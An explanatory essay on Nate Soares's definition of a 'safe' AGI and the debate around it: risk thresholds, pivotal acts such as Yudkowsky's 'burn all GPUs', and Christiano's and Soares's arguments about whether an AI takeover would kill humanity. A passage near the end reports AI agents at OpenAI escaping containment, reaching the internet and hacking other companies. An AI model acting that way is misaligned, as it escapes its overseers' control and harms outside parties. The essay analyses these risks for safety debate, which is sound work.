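# What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"? Nate Soares's definition and the replies to it

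## What Soares wrote and why he distrusts the word "safety"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can reason and act across about as many domains as a human, or more. Researchers who worry about its dangers often call their field "AI safety", but they have no shared test for whether an AGI is safe. In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a test with a deliberately very low bar. He calls an AGI "safe" if the chance that its deployment kills more than a billion people is 50% or less.

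His reasons rest on a few ideas already familiar around MIRI. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue either what its makers intend or what is good for people; writers differ on which. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, leans towards the latter and calls an AGI misaligned when its goals are very undesirable from a human perspective. The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is an action that stops anyone from building an AGI that destroys the world, and people usually imagine taking it with an AGI's help. Soares expects humanity, as things stand, to destroy itself with misaligned AGI, so he wants an AGI that can end the acute risk period before that happens.

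### The post of October 2022

Soares, who writes online as So8res, published his definition in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* on 7 October 2022. The short post appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two sites where people argue about AI risk. He introduced it as old news that he kept having to repeat in conversation. People kept describing him as an "AI safety" researcher, but he would rather say that he works on alignment. Making an AGI safe is only one part of the problem, and he thinks the word "safety" makes that part sound like the whole.

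Soares points out that his definition leaves out any notion of certainty or proof. He doubts that anyone will prove much about the AI systems that matter, and he does not think it fruitful to push for proofs. He adds that many people wrongly believe proofs were a key part of MIRI's strategy.

Soares explains the 50% threshold by comparing the task to finding a probabilistic circuit, a computation that uses random bits and so gives the right answer only some of the time. Suppose such a circuit answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 51% of runs. An engineer can run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only about 2% of the time. With 40,000 runs, the error drops to about three in 100,000. The hard part is finding a circuit that does better than chance. Nobody can deploy an AGI 10,000 times and take the majority result, so the comparison has to rest on a looser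 claim, that anyone who understands a system well enough to reduce near-certain disaster to even odds probably has most of the understanding needed to reduce the risk further.

Soares also requires the AGI to be useful. If someone deploys an AGI with less than even odds of a billion deaths, he suspects at first that they have merely kept it too weak to do much. When he wrote, people could already build AI systems that would not destroy the world. But if the developers can meet the same odds with an AGI capable of ending the acute risk period, Soares thinks they have probably solved most of the alignment problem and should find it easy to make the chance of disaster much lower. The definition is therefore useful only for powerful systems, and Soares says the hard part is building a system that is "safe and relevant".

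In the rest of the post, Soares explains that he wants people to use AI to bring about long-term outcomes close to the best possible, without killing everyone in the process. He isn't aiming to prevent every harm from AI. He thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, because how well anyone uses the universe's vast resources depends on how much good thinking they put into it.

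In the post, Soares does not discuss behavioural tests or any other way to find out whether a particular AGI meets the 50% threshold. He addressed that question in another post in November 2022.

### Where the figures come from

Soares credits the definition to his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky and quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (5 June 2022), a list of 43 numbered points on why AGI is likely to kill everyone. The 50% and the billion are in a part of the passage that Soares replaced with an ellipsis.

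In the missing sentence of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AGI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task". If its chance of killing more than one billion people is under fifty percent, he writes, "I'll take it". He adds that anyone who got that far could probably bring the chance under 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares makes the same point with his circuit. MIRI later put a revised version of the essay on its own website. This version keeps the figures and the misprint "fifty percent change", but mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use".

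Yudkowsky thinks the default outcome of AGI is death for everyone, so he would accept even odds of catastrophe from an AGI that performs the pivotal task. His sentence is only about that AGI. Soares turned it into a definition of "safe", which applies to any AGI, whatever it can do, so an AGI too weak to hurt anybody counts as safe. Yudkowsky's sentence already required the AGI to be useful, but Soares has to add that as a separate condition, and a reader who remembers only the definition will forget it.

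In June, Yudkowsky used the figures to explain what he means when he calls *alignment* lethally difficult, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." In October, Soares applied the same figures to "safe", in a post complaining that safety is a smaller thing than alignment. An AGI that clears the bar is therefore aligned in Yudkowsky's usage but only safe in Soares's. Soares agrees that clearing it with a powerful enough AGI would mean having solved most of alignment, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Still, people who cite the two figures as a minimum do not always mean the same thing.

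### What Soares thinks people hear

Soares worries that some people hear "AI safety" and conclude that a harmless, useless AGI would be a win. Yudkowsky had already answered them in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a sponge would do if all anyone needed were an object that does nothing dangerous, but building a sponge does not stop Facebook AI Research (his stock example of a careless competitor) from destroying the world six months later. He also complains that almost everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, which might lead them to build sponges anyway. Soares fears that the word "safety" helps a researcher build something weak, argue that it counts as an AGI, call it safe, and believe that the hard problem has become easier.

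He also thinks the word attracts people who believe that nobody should ever take a risk, even when the benefits clearly outweigh it. He associates this with the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an action that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it won't, and he calls it nonsense. He points out that engineers do not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else.

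In the same post, Soares also endorses researchers doing less work on AI capabilities and publishing less of it, to buy time for alignment. By the time he appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, he was MIRI's president and had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In the episode, he takes the stricter position that research toward superintelligence should be banned internationally. He can hold this position while rejecting the principle that all risk is unacceptable, because he thinks the present risk is far too high.

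The word "safety" may not be to blame for the no-risk reading. A commenter on LessWrong said that "safe AI" does suggest zero risk, but that "AI safety" sounds like "aircraft safety", and everyone knows that planes sometimes crash.

### The dispute over names

In a comment on Soares's EA Forum post, Thomas Woodside argued that Soares was worried about the wrong misreading. People hear what they want to hear, Woodside wrote, and believing that impotent systems would be enough was not the most common mistake at the time. He thought the word "alignment" had the same problem. OpenAI had promoted InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, as alignment work, but Woodside could not see that it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe.

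Woodside granted that people can misread "safety" too, for example as the job of stopping self-driving cars from crashing. But someone who reads it that way is at least thinking about AI systems that behave in unintended ways and cause harm, and can easily go on to imagine a much bigger accident. "Long-term near-optimal outcomes" conveys nothing specific to people outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities. One researcher will take it as a call to race toward a technological utopia and another as a call to stop image classifiers from making racist errors. Almost everyone in AI also already wants good outcomes and works on capabilities without any urging. Woodside thought the public message should be that AI must not cause an existential catastrophe, and knew no better word for that than "safety".

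Soares and Woodside both have only impressions of what other people understand. Soares had already conceded part of Woodside's case by writing that the meaning of "alignment" was itself slipping and that he might soon need a new word. Soares is also worried about how researchers choose problems, while Woodside is thinking about public messaging, and one term may not suit both audiences.

Other commenters suggested more specific names that kept the word "safety". One on LessWrong thought "AGI safety" was much better than "AI safety" and plausibly the least bad option, and would keep "safe and beneficial AGI" for the larger project. On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn proposed "AGI x-safety", with the x standing for "existential", to exclude isolated accidents with robots and cars. Colbourn also objected that "alignment" leaves out the governance needed to make sure that developers use aligned AI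 and that nobody builds unaligned AI. Rob Bensinger worried that many people take "existential risk" to mean only extinction, when it should cover anything that leaves the future far worse than it could have been. He still came to favor "AGI existential safety" as the most popular of the fairly unambiguous names. He kept "AI alignment" for the technical side, but noted that it can be confused with "value alignment" and "intent alignment", which other researchers use for narrower ideas.

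### How safety and alignment come apart

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI that would learn and think somewhat like a brain, distinguishes alignment from safety. He calls an AGI aligned if it is trying to do what its designers had in mind, and safe if its actual behaviour does not lead to what the designers would consider a catastrophic accident.

An AGI can be aligned and still unsafe. Its designers might ask it to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the same design makes nuclear weapons easier to build. Or they might ask it to create a better successor, and it might sincerely try but get the successor's motives wrong and lose control of it. An AGI can also be safe without being aligned. Byrnes imagines running an AGI of unknown motives in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, then cutting the power, incinerating the box unopened and launching the ashes into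 the sun. That would be perfectly safe, but the AGI would be useless because nobody would see its output. Once people read the output and act on it, the AGI can affect the world outside the box.

Byrnes considers other ways to make an AGI safe without aligning it, such as keeping it ignorant of humans or limiting it to low-impact actions. He finds them either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building AGI. He is more hopeful about getting from alignment to safety, because people with an aligned AGI could ask it to help them avoid the remaining accidents. He therefore treats safety and alignment as nearly the same problem in practice. This supports Soares's main point, since the systems that are safe without being aligned are mostly ones that, like a sponge, do very little.

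Byrnes's and Soares's definitions of "safe" still differ on one important case, an AGI that kills people because someone ordered it to. Byrnes counts only accidents, so if a murderer orders an AGI to kill everyone and it obeys, that is not a failure of AGI safety in his sense, just as "nuclear weapons safety" does not cover an authorised launch. Under Soares's wording, deaths count whether or not anyone intended them, so an AGI that would probably end up killing billions on its owner's orders is not safe.

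### Is safety only a proxy?

Soares's main objection to the word is that safety is a proxy for the actual goal, which is that "things go great in the long run". He says people should drop the label if it makes them confuse the two.

Aleksi Maunu, replying to So8res on the EA Forum, asked when safety, as a proxy goal, would ever conflict with the goal of a good future. Maunu took safety to mean being reasonably sure of preventing harm from the AI systems that people are likely to build. Anyone who achieved that, Maunu argued, would find a good future much easier to reach and could start arguing for it then. Safety also makes sense on many moral views, whereas people disagree about what a great future would be. They could work through those disagreements with less time pressure once the danger had fallen.

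The one conflict Maunu thought of while writing was permanent surveillance that stops anyone from developing advanced AI. A commenter called Linch added economic stagnation or deliberate degrowth, which would also prevent an AI catastrophe but would be very bad in the long run.

Both examples avoid disaster by having no AGI, so they count against making safety a field's goal but not against Soares's definition, which is about an AGI that someone deploys. But suppose an AGI runs the surveillance, kills nobody, and permanently ends the acute risk period. It meets both Soares's standard and his usefulness condition, yet it stops humanity from ever building the superintelligences that he thinks we must one day build. The only thing in the post that rules it out is his fuller description of the task, which requires the AGI to give humanity "breathing-room" to make the future go well. Maunu's order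 of work, with safety first and the great future later, therefore works only for measures that people can afterwards undo.

The philosopher William MacAskill has since made the broader case at length in *Better Futures* (2025), arguing that avoiding near-term catastrophe is not enough because a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, describes a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI, that the outcome is all or nothing and depends on alignment alone. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reject that view and want people to prepare for many other developments that very rapid AI progress would bring. If they are right, a field that renamed itself from "safety" to "alignment" would still be named after only one part of the problem.

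## Choosing how much risk still counts as safe

Soares and Yudkowsky set the threshold as low as 50% because they expect the risk to fall easily from there, to under 5% by Yudkowsky's guess. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Soares would release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing hundreds of millions. Another reader doubted that Soares, Yudkowsky or anyone else would be okay with releasing an AI that would kill hundreds of millions. A third pointed to the line in the post where Soares expects the risk to fall further. On this reading, the 50% threshold is a measure of progress in alignment research, not permission to deploy.

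That reading fits Soares's premises. If a little more work would cut the risk from 50% to 5%, deploying at 50% is foolish unless a competitor is about to deploy something worse. Yudkowsky expects such competitors. In the essay on MIRI's website, he writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The leader therefore has little time for the extra work, and Yudkowsky's "I'll take it" is easiest to understand as what he would accept if that time ran out.

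### Repeating a run and improving a design

The comparison with a probabilistic circuit makes the last part of the work look easy. Suppose each run of the circuit is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Over *n* runs, the share of right answers averages *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the majority to be right 99% of the time, *p* has to be about 2.326 standard deviations above one half, so

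*n* ≈ 2.326² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)²

This comes to about 13,500 runs at *p* = 0.51 but only about 130 at *p* = 0.6, so a slightly bigger edge over chance greatly reduces the number of runs needed.

All of this depends on the runs being independent. Suppose instead that the method has a 51% chance of always working and a 49% chance of never working. Every run then gives the same result, so the majority of 13,500 runs is right with probability 51%, the same as a single run. Much of the doubt about an AGI is probably of this kind, since copies of one system come from the same training and share its flaws.

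Soares's claim could still hold if developers improved the design instead of repeating the run. Before deployment, they would need to find out why their method fails in the remaining cases, because they could not learn from a failure that kills everyone. They would also need to fix one flaw without bringing back another. Yudkowsky gives reasons in his own essay to doubt that this is easy. He argues that many alignment problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. If the remaining failures are hidden in this way, reducing the risk from 50% to 5% could be as hard as getting it to 50%.

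A lot depends on how the developers got to 50%. If they understand how the AGI thinks and know roughly where it could go wrong, they can work on those weaknesses. But if they have an untested method that may or may not work, they are like the engineer whose runs all give the same result, and a little more effort may teach them nothing.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that the airline industry took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. Even though engineers could study every crash, the tenfold cut that Yudkowsky calls slight would have taken 25 years at a steady rate. Barak expects making AI safer to be harder, because developers have much less time and cannot judge a general system by a single outcome like a safe landing.

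### Whose probability it is

On the EA Forum, David Johnston asked Soares whether the 50% was Soares's own probability or that of a hypothetical person who knows as much as is practical about what the AGI will do. He also asked whether Soares thought that, if two such AGIs were deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, there was only a 25% chance that both would kill more than a billion people.

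The answer is 25% if the two outcomes are independent and 50% if they are fully correlated. For a correlation of *ρ* in between, it is 0.25 + 0.25*ρ*. Independence would mean that the AGI's behaviour really depends on small accidents. Full correlation would mean that the design is already either lethal or harmless and people do not know which.

A LessWrong commenter thought that a 50% chance of killing almost everyone "isn't a thing", because an AGI will preserve either nearly all of humanity or nearly none. Someone replied with a deliberately simple example in which the chance is 50% even though each outcome is all or nothing. A neural network starts training from a random seed, a number that fixes its initial state. Half the possible seeds might produce an AGI that preserves everyone, and the other half one that preserves nobody.

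The example also helps with Johnston's first question. Before the developers draw a seed, 50% is the best estimate anyone can make. Afterwards, a person who could read the trained network well enough would put the risk at 0% or 100%, while everyone else would still estimate 50%. The definition therefore needs to specify what the person making the estimate knows, which Soares's post does not specify.

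If people deploy more than one AGI, the total risk depends on how correlated the individual risks are. Seven AGIs that each have an independent 10% chance of killing a billion people are all "safe" by Soares's standard, yet the chance that at least one of them does so is 52%. If the risks were fully correlated, that chance would stay at 10%. Soares can set this aside only because he has in mind a single AGI that ends the acute risk period.

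### One AGI, two verdicts

People who work on AI disagree widely about the risk. Soares's estimate is among the higher ones. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported in October that Soares thinks it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have a decade left. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives several lower figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

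The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the measure of harm closest to Soares's. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the people alive, a little over 800 million, within a five-year period. Asked to imagine that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress was slow, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

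Even in the rapid scenario, which assumes that somebody builds AGI, the median expert gives only a 10% chance that all AI systems together cause a catastrophe of this size by the end of the century. A single AGI can't be riskier than all AI systems together, so this expert has to call an AGI "safe" unless they learn something particularly bad about it. Soares has to call the same AGI lethal. His figure of more than 50% already allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence within the decade, so his estimate for one that does get built must be higher.

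Estimates that do not assume AGI must be adjusted for the chance that it is deployed. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing a billion people within some period might think that AGI is unlikely to arrive by then but very dangerous if it does. The risk if AGI is deployed is at most 10% divided by the chance that somebody deploys it in that period, so it is no more than 50% as long as the chance of deployment is at least 20%. Most people who worry about AGI this decade think it is more likely than that, so if they gave a 10% estimate, they too would have to call AGI safe.

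No accepted method settles who is right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust, and quotes Hinton calling such numbers "a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that forecasters usually prove themselves when their predictions come true by a set deadline, a test that works badly for predictions of human extinction. He describes a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters that people can check. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, not far from the human experts' estimates. Even so, a developer could meet Soares's standard simply by choosing an optimistic assessor.

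### Deaths and loss of control

Soares's standard is based only on deaths, so an AGI that takes permanent control of the world but spares most people would meet it, as would one that is certain to kill 900 million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment as separate outcomes, and argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden catastrophe.

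How much this gap matters depends on how often an AI takeover would lead to mass death. In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the energy in living things, because the biosphere would freeze once the AI harvested the sun, and because humans might build a rival superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to lead that work at OpenAI, replied that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed them. He noted that humans would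 use more than a trillionth of their resources for many things, including helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

Christiano stopped at 50% because he saw other reasons for an AI to kill. AI systems at war with one another might seize resources or develop too fast for humans to survive. A fairly weak AI might carry out threats, or find that killing people was the only reliable way to stop them from resisting. Some AIs might have goals incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

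Soares answered that he had not thought about this much. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but suspected that it would then build an optimised copy of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He did not confidently rule out a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo, but this mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

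Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe. Telling them they will almost certainly die would, if untrue, frighten them about something that matters greatly to them. After revising his rough estimates downwards, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than half of all people if it took over at about 40%, and the chance that it would kill more than 99% at about 20%.

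Christiano's figure implies that an AGI certain to take over the world would have about a 50% chance of killing billions, which is just low enough to count as safe under Soares's standard. One that is 80% likely to take over would pass easily, with about a 40% chance. Christiano would accept neither, since he called the risk of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Counting deaths works as a measure of catastrophe only for people who, like Soares, think takeover nearly always kills. Christiano still distinguished takeover from mass death in September 2026, when Axios quoted him as expecting that without more robust alignment people will permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and adding that "most people could die" if they do. A standard that covered his worry would have to mention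 loss of control as well as deaths.

### Other places to set the bar

In *System Two Safety*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg (2023) set a human standard for safety rather than a numerical one. He said that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical and as aligned with human values as a "competent, highly ethical person". He granted that developers should aim higher, but said that such a person would at least not try to turn the world into paperclips.

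This bar rules out an AGI that takes over but kills no one, a case that a count of deaths would miss. It also assumes that a good person would stay good with an AGI's power. A LessWrong commenter on Soares's post recalled Yudkowsky saying in 2018 that he was pretty much okay with giving people like Christiano or Shulman the keys to the universe, because he expected them to give the keys back. When the commenter showed people this remark, many found it obvious, and many others replied that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

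Other industries do set numerical limits on risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites those for aircraft and British nuclear plants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a limit for AI in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, as PC Gamer reported in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers commit to explicit limits and gives an example.

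| Limit | Event | Highest acceptable chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares's standard | An AGI kills more than a billion people | 50% per deployment |
| Example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10% per year |
| British nuclear industry | Death | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| Russell's proposal | Human extinction | About 1 in 100 million per year |
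| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

The units differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The aviation limit is equivalent to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. Barak puts the actual record at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Regulators can check the limit against a huge number of flights, but nobody will have a record like that for the first powerful AGI.

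Soares's 50% is still 50 million times Russell's yearly limit. Russell starts from the dangers people already live with, such as asteroids, and asks what additional risk the human race would find reasonable. His limit is for deciding when developers may go ahead. If Soares's 50% only marks research progress, the two men can agree that when an AGI has just reached it, most of the scientific problem is solved but nobody should turn the AGI on yet. However, Soares calls such an AGI "safe", which most people would take as permission to turn it on.

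AI companies mostly avoid such numbers and instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift", applied to help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the companies' wording into common minimum standards. They calculate expected harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited for a defensible number.

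Anterola and colleagues' method for these two dangers covers people who misuse AI, whereas Soares mainly fears an AGI that kills in pursuit of its own goals. They also consider much smaller catastrophes, citing laws in California and New York that set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Soares's figure of a billion deaths is 20 million times the 50 deaths in those laws.

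### The argument over precaution

Soares's case against the precautionary principle is strongest when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of catastrophe if nobody deploys a certain AGI, and a 50% chance if somebody does and it ends the acute risk period. Refusing to deploy it because 50% is too high would nearly double the risk. But if the chance of catastrophe without it is 10%, deploying it makes the risk five times as great. People who compare the risks as Soares does can therefore still disagree about whether to deploy the AGI, depending on how high they think the risk is without it.

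The best reply comes from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post that collects safety limits from many industries. Soares appeals to ordinary engineering, and the post responds that engineers accept some risk, but most of their standards set it so low that failures basically never happen. One example is the Citicorp Center, a skyscraper for which a one-in-sixteen yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable. The post also denies that humanity faces any threat "against which superintelligence is our only hope". People risking everyone's lives with no second chance should therefore tolerate much less risk than they would for a skyscraper.

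Soares does see a looming threat in the AGI that someone else will build. But unlike an asteroid, this threat is being created by people, who could decide to stop. Soares now wants an international ban to stop them, and according to Gioino, he would buy up the chip supply chain to cut developers off if he had unlimited money. If a ban worked, waiting would be less dangerous, and by his own reasoning it would be reckless to deploy an AGI with a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He could defend deploying one only if the race went on and nobody had time to make it safer.

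## Requiring that the AGI be useful enough to matter

Competition is also why Soares does not think it is enough for an AGI to be harmless, since a harmless AGI would not stop other developers from carrying on. He requires that the AGI be able to end the acute risk period. He gives little argument for this requirement in his post because Yudkowsky had already argued for it in points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin*.

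### Why a sponge does not help

Yudkowsky's reasoning, in the version on MIRI's website, comes down to four premises:

1. Other developers will become able to build an AGI that destroys the world, even if today's leaders hold back. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
2. Only a very large act will stop all of them.
3. People cannot carry out such an act now, so they would need an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves.
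4. An AI that capable is never passively safe, meaning harmless through lack of power. Like a nuclear reactor core, it stays safe only if its builders designed it well and keep it that way.

If all this is true, humanity survives only if somebody builds an AGI that could kill everyone but doesn't. Yudkowsky's sponge wouldn't stop the other developers. He says that using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be cool but wouldn't stop them either.

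His example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He does not recommend it. Nanomachines would have to find chips all over a complicated world, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required, and uses it because he thinks every act that would work is too far outside respectable opinion to propose openly. He also uses it as a quick test of alignment proposals, by asking how each would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He finds that many proposals only work for systems too weak to do this.

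One reply is that an AI might be brilliant at a single harmless thing. Yudkowsky answers that skills generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. On LessWrong, one commenter imagined an AGI that designs nanotechnology and cannot think about itself, its operators or anything except small physical structures. Another asked how it would cope with unexpected phenomena, and called it a fancy hammer rather than an AGI. Some highly skilled systems are narrow, such as AlphaFold 2, which Yudkowsky mentions earlier in the essay and which only predicts the shapes of proteins. The difficulty is finding an equally narrow skill that would be enough to stop every other developer.

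The third premise has a bigger gap. Yudkowsky writes that people can't solve the problem now because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want it solved. But opponents can change their minds, and governments that agreed to stop AGI development would not need a superhuman mind to help. Yudkowsky considered this in 2022 and thought that even if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

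### Critch on who should act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to pivotal acts in April 2022, before *AGI Ruin* came out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI leaves the other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI later. But he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force, whether by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware or threatening them.

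Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it gets to AGI. The company can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology. An AI too weak to stop anybody could therefore still matter as evidence.

Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does damage. A company planning one has to hire people willing to take a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and they will have trouble trusting outsiders and eventually one another. Once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Other companies, afraid of an attack on their property, will race harder and take more risks. Critch doesn't object to humanity developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he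 doesn't want AGI developers to plan this.

A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions, but are not making a logical mistake. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reply seems right, and it makes the dispute mostly about politics.

Critch tried to say more about the alternative in June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, and he takes this as a reason not to let any single actor attempt a pivotal act. He would rather have many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

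Yudkowsky asked in the comments what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software first. He also asked who would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Another commenter argued that any system able to detect rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. If so, Critch's many actors would themselves need a very capable and trustworthy AI to build their defences. They would share control of it, which might be a great improvement, but an AI that was merely harmless, like a sponge, would not be enough.

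### The exchange on the EA Forum

Aidan O'Gara, who comments as aogara, brought Critch's objection to the discussion of So8res's post. He did not think it was a good plan to build an AI that carries out a pivotal act. He described safety as "an ongoing process" with several layers, and cited Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on the safety of machine learning. Hendrycks divides the work into four parts:

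- robustness, which means building models that withstand attackers and unusual situations
- monitoring, which means detecting misuse and unexpected abilities
- alignment, which means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely
- systemic safety, which means reducing wider risks in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied that a successful pivotal act would require all four items on Hendrycks's list. A developer can therefore use the list to decide what work to do, but not to choose between a pivotal act and some other plan. Bensinger agreed that safety is an ongoing process, and said that an act which merely delays disaster has failed. He answered the complaint that nobody would have consented to the act by saying that a fire department should put out a fire before asking everyone for their views. He then challenged O'Gara to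 describe an alternative. Bensinger said that computing power would keep getting cheaper and AGI methods more efficient until somebody could train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, and he asked what the most likely way to prevent that was.

O'Gara answered that such an AGI might not be able to destroy the world. He expected governments and companies to stay well ahead of individuals, so that their stronger AI could contain weaker AI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. He also thought governments could be competent, citing the Biden administration's restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China and the small number of countries with nuclear weapons (eight by his count, though the usual count is nine). He admitted that gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was a strong counterexample. He thought governments might act strongly after serious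 warning shots, or once researchers and policy leaders understood the danger. He would be much more open to dramatic pivotal acts if a company were about to invent a single AGI that could destroy the world.

This deals better with the hobbyist at home than with the five rivals Yudkowsky expects to catch up within two years. And stronger AI can protect people from weaker AI only if the stronger AI is safe. O'Gara therefore also needs the AGI to be useful, though his has to keep up a defence for years, while Yudkowsky's has to do one enormous thing. A commenter on Critch's first post similarly suggested that a safe leading AI could protect people with vaccines, deterrence and help in reaching compromises, but later noticed that a project that spends time and money on safety may lose its lead.

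Events in 2026 offer some evidence on this but don't settle it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not give even a partial public account until the end of July. A company that can't contain its own agents, and is slow to tell anyone, is a poor guard against other people's agents. But these agents did not take over anything that people couldn't take back, which is roughly what O'Gara would have predicted for AI at this level.

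Greg Colbourn had said that alignment would not be enough without governance, and Bensinger responded with three ways to limit the spread of AGI. People could do it with existing technology, for instance through a lasting global ban on GPUs outside one central project, with monitoring everywhere. They could also use early AGI, or some other new technology such as nanotechology or whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger thought the ban "seems impossible", although more modest coordination might buy a little time. He found the other two options promising. To use early AGI, people would have to choose the right task, make the AGI capable of it, align the AGI with it, and afterwards hand control back to some reasonable decision-making process.

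Colbourn thought that using early AGI this way was about as impossible as fully aligning one, and that trying to do it unilaterally would be dangerous. A team with a rival close behind might launch an AGI it only believes to be safe. Or the rival might see its GPUs starting to melt and launch its own half-aligned AGI. Colbourn compared this to mutually assured destruction among people who want to save the world. He conceded that achieving effective global governance might look impossible, but thought it was more likely to work.

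Colbourn and Bensinger each call the other's plan close to impossible, and neither offers much evidence. But Colbourn's point about racing shows a gap in Soares's standard, which counts only the risk from deploying a particular AGI. If rivals know that the AGI's builders intend to disable everyone else's hardware, the plan can lead to deaths before the AGI exists, and the standard would not count them.

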